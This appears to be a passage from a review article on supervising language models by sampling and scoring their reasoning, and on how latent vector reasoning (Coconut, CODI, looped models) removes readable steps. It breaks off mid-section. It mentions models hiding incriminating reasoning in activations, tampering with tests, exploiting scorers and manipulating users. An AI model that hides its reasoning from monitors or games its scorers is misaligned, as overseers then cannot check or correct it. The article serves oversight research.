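# Sampling-based oversight of models that reason in continuous latents

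## Best-of-N, step scoring, tree search and the move from words to vectors

Sampling-based oversight means supervising a language model by drawing several of its reasoning trajectories and judging, selecting or extending them. A trajectory is one complete series of intermediate steps leading to an answer. Researchers developed the tools for this between about 2021 and 2023, assuming that the model writes its steps in words. Since late 2024, a growing line of research has studied latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are vectors (long lists of numbers inside the network) and only the final answer appears as text. Latent reasoning models can reach an answer in fewer steps than models that write out their working, so they need less compute. But an overseer has no intermediate text to judge, and the reasoning no longer includes the random draws that produce alternative trajectories.

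### How a model samples a chain of thought

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each input token into a vector (its embedding) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The output of the top layer at the last position is the last hidden state, h. Multiplying h by a matrix W gives one score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

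p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where z = Wh

The software draws the next token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* presents this loop as the basic form of text completion. The temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax is applied, controls how varied the draws are. At a temperature near zero, the software picks the most probable token almost every time, and at 1 the distribution is unchanged.

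Suppose a model has just written "3 × 12 =" and gives the token "36" a probability of 0.90, "34" a probability of 0.06 and "38" a probability of 0.04. In a hundred runs, the model will write "34" about six times. When it does, "34" becomes part of the input to every later step.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It is sampled one token at a time, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Two runs on the same question can diverge at any token. In a transformer, the standard architecture, information moves upward through the layers and can return to the early layers only through a token the model has written. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the chain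 of thought at some point.

### Choosing among several solutions

Take a small problem. Pens come in boxes of 12; Mara buys 3 boxes and gives away 8 pens; how many pens remain? The answer is 28. Suppose six draws from a weak model give these solutions:

| Sample | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 8 = 28 | 28 |
| B | 12 − 8 = 4; 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 |
| C | 12 − 8 = 4; 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 |
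| D | 3 × 12 = 34; 34 − 8 = 28 | 28 |
| E | 12 − 8 = 4; 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 12 |
| F | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 + 8 = 44 | 44 |

Majority voting, or self-consistency, takes the most common final answer. Here it returns the wrong answer, 12, because more samples make the same mistake (taking 8 pens out of every box) than use the right method. The right answer was still among the six samples, so this problem counts towards coverage, or pass@N, which is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is right. Coverage is the upper limit on the accuracy of any selection method, since none can pick an answer that the model never produced.

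Best-of-N samples N candidates and, instead of taking a vote, keeps the one that a scorer rates highest. An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished trajectory, and developers usually train it on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. By that standard A and D are equally good, although D contains two slips that happen to cancel. A process reward model scores each step. It might give A's two steps 0.95 and 0.90, and D's two steps 0.05 and 0.10. Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number per solution, and two published methods both rank A above D. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the step scores, which gives 0.855 for A and 0.005 for D. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest step score, which gives 0.90 for A and 0.05 for D.

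Beam search scores solutions before they are complete. With a beam of two, the model proposes several first steps, say "3 × 12 = 36", "12 − 8 = 4" and "3 × 12 = 34". The scorer rates them and the search keeps the best two. The model then proposes several continuations of each, and the search again keeps the best two. Tree search is more general. It can hold many branches open and return to an earlier one when the current branch looks poor. To judge a partial trajectory, it may use rollouts, which are continuations run from that point to an answer. Searching step by step concentrates computation on promising beginnings, but a scoring error at an early step can permanently discard a good solution. With a weak scorer, it can be safer to choose among complete solutions. In early experiments reported in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and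 colleagues (2022) found that choosing after every step at test time gave a final-answer error 1 to 2% worse than choosing among complete solutions.

### What an overseer gets from each tool

At a minimum, sampling provides alternatives. Even majority voting, which ignores the reasoning, shows how far the model's answers agree, and disagreement is an easily obtained warning sign. Token probabilities add a rough measure of how much more likely the model is to produce one text than another, without any computation beyond the run itself. A trained scorer can be used to withhold answers as well as to choose between them. Uesato and colleagues withheld answers on the 30% of problems where the selected solution had the lowest scores, and the error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

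Step scores show where a solution goes wrong, so a human reviewer can check that step. Beam and tree search let an overseer act on the scores while the model is still reasoning. All of this is easier because the steps are text, which both people and unrelated models can read. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* that a reward model for text can have a different architecture from the model it scores. An overseer can therefore use a smaller, older or better-understood model as the judge.

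Most research on these tools has aimed at accuracy, but an overseer may need more than a correct answer. Someone who only wants the right number of pens has no reason to prefer A to D, but an overseer does, because D's method will fail on the next problem. An overseer may also want to reject a trajectory for reasons that no answer key covers, such as a plan to tamper with a test. Korbak and colleagues describe monitors, automated systems that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious passages so that someone can block, replace or review the response. They observe that even a monitor with many false alarms may be usable if drawing a fresh sample takes little compute, which is the simplest form of oversight by sampling.

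They also acknowledge that the written chain is incomplete. Incriminating reasoning may take place in the network's activations while the text looks harmless, and training directly on the chain of thought may make it a less faithful record. Readable steps give an overseer something to examine, but whether they contain the reasoning that matters has to be tested separately.

### Right answers by wrong reasoning

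In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to measure how often its correct answers followed faulty reasoning. They defined the trace error rate as the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one faulty step.

"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" compared a model trained to imitate human-written solutions with one trained by reinforcement learning only on whether its final answers were right. With majority voting over 96 samples, the two had nearly the same final-answer error, 22.3% and 23.5%, but their trace error was 11.4% and 19.8%. In one faulty trace, about a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, the model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer of 12 masks for two days.

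Using a reward model to choose among the imitation model's samples closed much of the gap. Trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4% with an outcome reward model and to 3.5% with a process reward model. The best system reached 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier work. These estimates come from 200 problems per model, and the annotators disagreed often enough to leave wide ranges around them, so the direction of the improvement is more certain than its exact size.

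The researchers were surprised by how well the outcome reward model performed. It was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with labels based on final answers 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a sound step is simpler than working out the answer. They also warned that the result might not extend beyond mathematics, because bad steps in mathematics seldom lead to good answers. In other fields, undesirable behaviour can help produce a highly rated result. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

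### Human labels and rollout labels

A process reward model learns from labelled steps, and what its scores mean depends on where the labels come from. Uesato and colleagues had about 9,900 step labels from people. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems came from MATH, a harder benchmark of competition mathematics. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. To learn more from each label, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

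They then drew 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems and used different methods to choose among them. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and majority voting for 69.6%. The advantage of step scoring grew with the number of samples. Because the two reward models were trained on different data, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison, using the large process reward model to label identical sets of solutions. Step labels still gave clearly better results. Lightman and colleagues also saw a benefit for alignment, since step labels reward reasoning that people endorse. The safer method was also more accurate here, but they did not know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

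Math-Shepherd labels steps without human labellers. Peiyi Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimate it with rollouts. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from that step, and a program compares each final answer aⱼ with the reference answer a*. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach a*, (1/N) Σⱼ 1[aⱼ = a*], where 1[·] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The hard label is 1 if any rollout reaches a* and 0 if none does. They used N = 8 and trained on the hard labels because these fitted a standard language-model pipeline.

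In the pen problem, a person would mark "12 − 8 = 4" as a mistake because it misreads the question. Suppose that only one of eight rollouts from that step reaches 28, by abandoning the step and starting again from 36. The soft label is then 0.125, but the hard label is 1, the same as for a perfect step. A weak completer can cause the opposite error on a difficult problem by failing to finish from a sound step. Rollout labels therefore estimate a particular completer's chance of success from a step, which can differ from the human judgement of whether the step is acceptable.

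Peiyi Wang and colleagues acknowledge the noise and show that the method works despite it. When choosing among 256 solutions from DeepSeek-67B, their reward model reached 93.3% on GSM8K and 47.0% on the 500 MATH problems. An outcome reward model reached 92.6% and 45.3%, and majority voting 88.2% and 45.4%. The gains over outcome scoring are modest, but the labels require no human time. Nobody has to understand a step to label it, which matters a great deal for latent reasoning. A rollout needs only an answer key and a model that can continue from a given point, so researchers can apply the method to vectors, which human labellers can't interpret. An overseer may be able to use the resulting score to select correct answers while learning very little about why one trajectory is better than another.

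Later reward models still work with text. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a move towards generative process reward models, which write out a rationale before giving a verdict, so that the judgment is readable as well as the step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to verifiers that learn from formal checking tools instead of human annotation, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies step scoring to biological laboratory protocols. Step scoring has weaknesses even when every step is in plain language. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models typically generalise badly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse there than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) reviews a further risk, that a model trained against such a scorer can learn to exploit the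 scorer's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

### Replacing the words with vectors

Uesato and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people can directly supervise reasoning steps in natural language, unlike repeated computations inside a network's activations. Latent reasoning moves the steps into those activations. It is popularly called "neuralese" online, which the essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* defines as reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence. Researchers have described several designs, which remove different amounts of what an overseer could previously use.

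Most later experiments build on Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After the question, a special token switches the model into latent mode. The model then feeds its last hidden state h directly back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model would convert h into probabilities, draw a token and feed in that token's embedding. Each vector fed back this way is a latent thought. After a fixed number of latent thoughts, a second special token switches the model back to language, and it writes the answer. The paper leaves the next-token distribution undefined in latent mode. One can still compute softmax(Wh) to inspect a latent thought, but the model doesn't sample from it, so the same question produces the same latent thoughts on every run.

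A model does not learn to work this way on its own, so Hao and colleagues train it in stages. It first learns from complete written solutions, such as "3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 8 = 28; answer 28". In the next stage, latent thoughts replace the first written step, and the model has to produce the rest. Each later stage replaces one more written step. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so a latent thought has to help predict that text but need not encode the step it replaced.

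Using GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and six latent thoughts, Coconut solved 34.1% of GSM8K problems. GPT-2 solved 42.9% with a written chain of thought and 16.5% with no intermediate steps. Without the curriculum, Coconut solved only 14.4%. On ProsQA, a logic task that requires finding a path through a graph, Coconut scored 97.0% against 77.5% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues took this as a sign that a latent thought can hold several possible next steps at once. But their own control, which kept the curriculum and replaced the latent thoughts with fixed filler tokens, scored 96.6%, so the curriculum could account for nearly all of the gain. On GSM8K the filler version scored 24.1%, ten points below Coconut, which is better evidence that feeding vectors back into the model contributes something.

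CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, keeps Coconut's feedback loop, with a small extra network between one latent thought and the next, and replaces the staged curriculum with self-distillation. A single model learns two tasks together. As teacher it learns to write out the full solution. As student it produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. The link between the two is the token just before the answer, the colon in "The answer is:". At that position the training penalises the difference between the student's hidden activations and the teacher's, in every layer, with the teacher's values held fixed. The total loss is a weighted sum,

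L = α·L(teacher) + β·L(student) + γ·L(distillation)

Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's solutions. Otherwise the teacher could copy the result from that step, and its activations would hold little of the reasoning the student is meant to learn. On GSM8K with GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7%, close to the 44.1% of a model that writes its steps. With a Llama model of about one billion parameters, it scored 55.6%, against 61.6% for the model that writes its steps. The researchers averaged ten runs for the written baseline because its output varies, but reported only one for the latent models because they are deterministic and give the same output every time.

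Looped models, or models with recurrent depth, run the same layers several times before they produce a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers: two that read the input, four that repeat, and two that produce the output. With 32 repetitions, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The repeated block starts from a random vector, but the design encourages the computation to settle on the same result from any starting point, which works against using the random start to sample alternative trajectories. In preliminary experiments, adding noise at each repetition did not help either.

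*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used looping in a larger training run to produce Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. After each pass through the layers, a small learned gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. The loop ends once the accumulated probability crosses a set threshold, so the decision to stop also involves no random draw. Ouro matched ordinary models two to three times its size on most benchmarks.

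A looped model still ends every cycle with a probability for each possible next token, so it can write a chain of thought. An overseer can sample and score that text as before, although more of the reasoning may happen between one word and the next. Coconut and CODI remove the written steps altogether. Other designs lie in between, such as soft tokens, which are weighted averages of word embeddings, and codebooks, which restrict each vector to one entry from a finite learned set.

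The problem is therefore most severe in Coconut and CODI. These models still sample tokens when they write the answer, but as Wang, Vu and colleagues point out, all the sampled answers come from the same latent trajectory. You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, add that the trajectory has no built-in likelihood to rank it by, and that existing process reward models cannot evaluate it. An engineer can inject noise to create alternatives, train a new scorer on the vectors, or put discrete choices back into the network. We need evidence to determine whether any of these measures makes the answers more accurate, and whether it also lets an overseer see what the reasoning is and change its course.

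## Theory: what a sampled token gives an overseer and a vector does not

### One trajectory per question

In a Coconut-style model, the network computes each latent thought from the question x and the latent thoughts before it:

h(t+1) = f(h(1), …, h(t), x)

The function f contains no random draw, so the question fixes the whole trajectory, and the model samples only the words of its answer. For a model that writes its reasoning, the probability of an answer a is a sum over every chain of thought y that the model might write:

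p(a | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · p(a | x, y)

For the latent model, this sum has a single term, p(a | x, h), because the question x produces only one trajectory, h. A hundred sampled answers show how much the wording or the final number varies after that reasoning, but they give no information about other ways of reasoning.

Suppose a problem has one good approach, and a model that writes its steps starts on it with probability 0.3. Eight independent samples include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. A deterministic model that settles on a different approach never finds the good one, however many answers an overseer draws. The two models can still do equally well on a single attempt. Over 100 such problems, the deterministic model might settle on the good approach 30 times, and the sampling model would average the same on its first try. With eight tries per problem, the sampling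 model would find the good approach on about 94 problems, and the deterministic model still on only 30. An overseer could reword the question to get other trajectories, but would then not know whether a difference came from the wording or from real uncertainty about the method.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the lack of a trajectory probability matters for training. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a developer samples several chains of thought, then adjusts the network to make the successful ones more probable and the others less so. This requires the log-probability of each chain, which a latent trajectory doesn't have. Training can still change latent thoughts indirectly, by making the right answer more probable and passing the correction back through f, but it cannot favour one trajectory over another when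 only one exists.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proves that deterministic reasoning also limits what a model can compute. Its latent model samples output tokens but reasons deterministically between them, as Coconut does. Xu and Sato consider approximate counting, such as estimating how many settings of some true-or-false variables satisfy a logical formula. For some formulas, random trials quickly give a reliable estimate, and nobody knows an equally efficient method without randomness. Xu and Sato assume that for some of these problems no such method exists. Under that assumption, a model with a polynomial number of written steps can approximate certain counts and probability distributions that no latent model with a polynomial number of steps can. In an experiment on colouring graphs so that neighbouring points differ, the model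 that wrote out its steps came closer to sampling all valid colourings evenly, while the looped latent model concentrated on a smaller group of them. The theorem covers counting and sampling problems, so it does not establish a similar gap on ordinary reasoning questions.

### What noise restores

The simplest repair is to draw each latent thought at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the vector the network would otherwise have produced. If μ is that centre, σ the spread and d the number of entries in the vector, then

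ln p(h) = −(d/2) · ln(2πσ²) − ‖h − μ‖² / (2σ²)

Adding these values over the steps gives a log-density for the whole trajectory. The same question now produces different trajectories, each with its own log-density.

*Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (2026) lists several ways of introducing the randomness, including plain Gaussian noise, learned samplers and dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. *GTS* (2026) attaches a learned Gaussian sampler to an unchanged language model. The sampler's density has an exact formula, so a developer can compute the likelihood ratio p_new(h) / p_old(h), which compares how likely the same trajectory h is before and after an update. Dropout has no such simple formula. The method of You, Liu and colleagues therefore runs each step four times with different parts switched off, fits a Gaussian to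 the four results, and uses it to score the vector the model produced. This Gaussian stands in for the true distribution, so updates based on it improve the expected reward only under further conditions.

A density is less useful than a token probability for ranking trajectories. Ranking compares one sampler's density at two different points, and a change of coordinates can reverse the order. The likelihood ratio above avoids this problem because it compares two samplers at the same point. Even in fixed coordinates, the ranking may reflect little but chance. GPT-2's vectors have 768 entries, so when the noise has the same spread in every direction, the log-density of a single draw has a standard deviation of √(768/2), or about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). Two ordinary draws can therefore differ in density by a factor of hundreds of millions just because one noise vector is longer.

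A density does not make the alternatives meaningful either. In the pen problem, "3 × 12 = 36" and "12 − 8 = 4" are different readings of the question, and the model learned from text to give each some probability. Gaussian noise moves the vector in directions that have no such connection to the problem. If the later computation ignores those directions, eight trajectories will all follow the same reasoning. If the noise is large enough to affect the computation, it may spoil the reasoning without producing another valid approach. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) warns that naive exploration of a high-dimensional latent space is unstable and tends to reach meaningless states. A learned sampler might find better directions, but having a density does not guarantee this.

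### How far best-of-N can move a model

Once a latent model draws independent trajectories, best-of-N applies to it as it does to text, and so does a limit on how much selection can change the output. Let p be the distribution of single samples and q the distribution of the samples that best-of-N returns. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of ln(q/p), measures how far q has moved from p. For N independent samples,

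KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

The limit is about 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256.

To see why, we can replace each candidate with its percentile rank u, which is its place in the distribution of scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with ties broken at random. The rank of a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, whereas the highest of N ranks has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence between these two distributions is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N. Converting ranks back into candidates cannot increase the divergence, because applying the same procedure to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart. The argument holds whether or not the candidates are text.

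The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had often treated it as an equality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved the bound for finite sets of outputs and gave the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the better output almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to infinite sets, which covers continuous vectors. The main condition is that selection depends only on the candidates' scores.

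This gives an overseer some protection against a bad scorer. If single samples are of some harmful type with probability r, best-of-N returns that type with probability at most N·r, because at least one of the N draws must be harmful. With N = 16, a trajectory that has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled is returned with probability at most sixteen in a million, even if the scorer always prefers it. The benefit is also limited. Mroueh proved that if the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, best-of-N raises the average score by at most √(2σ²·KL), which is about 1.9σ for N = 16. The gain in true quality can be smaller, because the highest-scoring candidates include ones the scorer overrates.

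Both results measure divergence from the sampler being used. A deterministic latent model produces N identical trajectories, so the divergence is zero and selecting among them achieves nothing. With added noise, divergence is measured from the noisy model, and staying within 1.84 nats of that model provides no assurance if the noise has already damaged the reasoning. The bound also assumes independent complete samples, so it does not directly apply to a search that repeatedly extends the best partial trajectories.

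### The case for vectors

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or 16.6 bits, and usually far less. In the earlier example, where the model gave "36" a probability of 0.90, "34" 0.06 and "38" 0.04, the sampled token carries about 0.57 bits on average. A GPT-2 latent thought has 768 entries, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* uses this difference to explain the appeal of latent reasoning, since feeding back the vector keeps the information in the last layer, almost all of which is lost when a token is sampled.

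That argument is informal. Storage space is only an upper limit, and a network may use a small part of it. A model that writes its reasoning also has more memory than its tokens, since later steps can read the activations of earlier steps at each layer. The token restricts only the information that passes from the top of the network back to the bottom.

Proofs give a more specific reason to prefer vectors. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied graph reachability, the task of deciding which of two points one can reach from a starting point by following one-way links. They constructed a two-layer transformer in which the latent thought after c steps is

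h(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) · Σ u(v), summed over all v in V(c)

Here V(c) is the set of points reachable within c steps, |V(c)| is its size, and u(v) is the embedding of point v. One vector therefore holds every branch of the search at once, which the researchers call a superposition.

The first layer copies the two endpoints of each link onto a marker token for that link. In the second layer, the current latent thought attends to every link that starts at a point it already contains, and adds the points where those links end. A final operation removes weak traces of other points and gives the remaining points equal weight. If the start leads to A and B, A leads to C, and B leads to D, the first latent thought contains the start, A and B, and the second contains all five points. A written chain would have to follow A or B first and perhaps backtrack.

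The construction needs about as many latent steps as the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two of its points. For a fixed-depth transformer that writes discrete tokens, the best method known takes on the order of n² steps for a graph with n points. Zhu and colleagues do not prove that written reasoning must be slower, so a shorter written method may exist.

Xu and Sato prove, under a standard but unproved assumption about circuits, that latent reasoning can solve problems that written reasoning cannot when the number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. A latent model can evaluate all the operations at one level of a calculation together, whereas a written chain may have to record them one by one. For example, adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds in parallel but 1,023 steps one addition at a time. The latent model's vectors must grow with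 the problem, however. In Xu and Sato's experiments on evaluating arithmetic expressions, a looped model reached 99.4% accuracy with four iterations, and a model with 64 written steps reached 82.5%.

Superposition makes the model less dependent on sampling, but it does not give an overseer separate alternatives. The branches share one vector, so a scorer that rejects the vector rejects all of them. In the mathematical construction, an overseer could identify the branches by comparing the vector with each point's embedding, and then remove one, because every point has its own known embedding at right angles to the others. In an ordinary problem, the overseer has no such list of embeddings for the intermediate ideas.

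### The case for discrete steps

Committing to one branch helps when a calculation requires exact intermediate results. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) proves, in a theoretical model, that high certainty about each decision allows precise execution but inhibits exploration, while low certainty helps search but lets errors build up. The paper uses this trade-off to explain why Coconut did so well on ProsQA and so poorly on GSM8K. The explanation fits the GSM8K result better, because Coconut's own control scored nearly as well on ProsQA with filler tokens in place of latent thoughts, so it had none to explore with.

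A related, informal argument is that sampling tokens removes small errors, as digital signals do. Suppose a small error enters the last hidden state but "36" remains the chosen token. The next step then receives the standard embedding of "36", so that input no longer contains the error. If the model feeds back the vector itself, the error carries over. If each step enlarged an error by a fifth, twenty steps would multiply it by about 38. Sampling can also turn slight uncertainty into a complete mistake by drawing "34", but the mistake is then in a form that a step scorer can identify.

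Discrete tokens also keep the model close to its training data. The embedding of "36" appears many times during pre-training, whereas a latent thought can lie anywhere in the space, including regions where neither the model nor a scorer has been trained. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue that pre-training also makes written reasoning readable, because a model trained to predict human text tends to use words roughly as people do. This too is an informal argument, and they expect it to weaken if developers greatly increase training that rewards only correct answers.

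Discrete tokens are not necessarily readable. A developer can give a model a thousand new symbols with no assigned meaning and let it reason in those. Each symbol would have a probability, and an overseer could sample, compare and search over sequences of them, but would not learn what a sequence meant by doing so.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, at Google DeepMind, propose opaque serial depth as a measure of how much reasoning an architecture allows that an overseer can't see. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. It counts only operations that must happen one after another, so a thousand multiplications done in parallel have a depth of one.

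To calculate this depth, an engineer treats the network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. A sum of k numbers has depth log₂ k, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs. The engineer marks the interpretable points, normally the input and output tokens, and finds the longest path from one such point to another that passes through no others. The researchers give the example of a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function, so its depth is 2. The second needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function, so its depth is 4. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, which adds 3 and brings the total to 9.

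The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally impractical, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated at most 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. They also worked out how depth grows with the number of layers L, the total number of tokens T, the vector width D and the number of latent steps S:

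| Architecture | Longest opaque path | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its reasoning | Up through the layers, for one token | L(log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers | Up through the layers and along the sequence | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous chain of thought | Through the whole network at every latent step | L·S(log T + log D) |
| Model with unreadable memory kept between queries | Through any number of earlier queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

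In a transformer that writes its reasoning as text, a longer chain of thought adds very little opaque serial depth, because each new token interrupts the hidden computation with something an overseer can read. In a continuous chain of thought, every extra step adds the depth of another full pass. Adding random noise to the vectors can restore sampling, but it doesn't reduce opaque serial depth, because a noisy vector is no easier to read than a clean one.

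The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no precise test for that. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a more specific rule for its version, NLS depth. An intermediate step counts only if its output tokens got their meanings from pre-training on human-understandable material and later changes do not turn them into a code for some other kind of data. This excludes Coconut's vectors, soft tokens and newly invented symbols. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not disqualify a step, even if the text becomes garbled. Developers can therefore calculate NLS depth before training a model, but they cannot use it to detect a chain of thought that training has made unreadable.

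For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4·log₂(width) + log₂(sequence length) + 17), with both logarithms rounded up

The one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum sequence of 32,768 tokens, which gives a depth of 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood's detailed count is 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same model, mainly because Redwood lets a single operation do more work. Depths are therefore comparable only when they are calculated the same way.

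By the same formula, one pass through the 12 layers of GPT-2 has a depth of about 800, so Coconut's six latent thoughts come to about 4,800. Redwood puts every open model that reasons in text at 17,000 or less. The small latent models in current experiments are thus no deeper than large ordinary ones. The concern is about scale, since a thousand latent steps would multiply the depth of a single pass by a thousand. Running a looped model's layers twice doubles its depth, which Redwood estimates takes three to four years of ordinary scaling. Companies have begun to use the concept too. OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

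The measure can be misleading. Most of the calculated depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, comes from repeatedly normalising 16 numbers, a step that uses no learned parameters. Redwood accepts that this calculation could not hide dangerous reasoning, and regards the high figure as a flaw in its own definition of the measure.

### What the proofs leave open

The theorems on superposition and parallel computation show that suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is an empirical question. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition in three kinds of model and found signs of it only in small models trained from scratch on the task. One of these, a two-layer model, solved 94.5% of problems with its latent thoughts and 13.8% without them. Similarly, Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch,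 and it learned a search much like the one in their proof.

Pretrained models behaved differently when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned four of them with Coconut's curriculum on ProsQA, a task designed to reward parallel search. Removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer was already the leading candidate at the first latent position, where a search should still have been evaluating intermediate points. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to find the answer in a single pass and then copy it forward. When they fed averaged word embeddings to models with no latent training, each average collapsed to a single word within the first few layers.

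Opaque serial depth also measures capacity, but it is useful even without knowing what training did. A low figure limits how many dependent steps in a row a model could carry out between one readable token and the next, whatever its weights. A model with a high figure may not use all that depth, so the figure is not evidence that it reasons in secret.

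## Small-model experiments: adding noise to latent thoughts and ranking the results

Adding noise makes a latent model follow different trajectories for the same question. In October 2025, two groups used small models and grade-school word problems to test whether those trajectories reach answers that the undisturbed model misses, and whether a scorer can pick those answers out. The groups' results differed less than their conclusions. Wang et al. concluded that reward models trained in the usual way bring only marginal gains, while You et al. concluded that best-of-N and beam search do carry over to latent reasoning once the sampler and scorer are redesigned.

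### Dropout on Coconut

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 with the original Coconut recipe, using six latent thoughts, two for each written step they replace. To add randomness only to the reasoning, they used dropout, which is normally reserved for training, while the model produced its latent thoughts and turned it off for the answer. They then compared several ways of choosing among the samples. The table gives percentages of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

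| Samples per problem | Coverage | Majority voting | Process reward model | Outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| 4 | 38.7 | 31.6 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 31.5 |
| 16 | 42.6 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 32.4 |
| 32 | 44.4 | 32.2 | 32.8 | 31.4 |

With 16 samples per problem, the model produced at least one right answer on 562 problems. The process reward model chose a right answer on 440 of them, 30 more than a single noisy run solved and 16 more than majority voting. It chose a wrong answer on the other 122. Ranking the samples by the probability the model assigned to its own answer did no better than picking one at random.

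The samples also differ less than the rise in coverage suggests. Sixteen runs gave only 2.6 different answers on average, and 4.95 of the 16 were correct. All the correct runs came from the 42.6% of problems that count towards coverage, so those problems averaged about 11.6 correct runs out of 16. The model gets most of these problems right with or without noise. The added coverage comes from a smaller group of problems where few samples are correct. Majority voting fails on those because it picks the most common answer, so an overseer needs a scorer that can recognise the rare correct one.

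### What the scorers learned

Wang and colleagues adapted Math-Shepherd's rollout labels to latent thoughts. They drew five trajectories for each training problem, kept one for each distinct answer, and ran ten rollouts from every latent thought. The process reward model was a copy of Coconut with a small extra network that scored each latent thought, and the outcome reward model gave one score to the whole trajectory.

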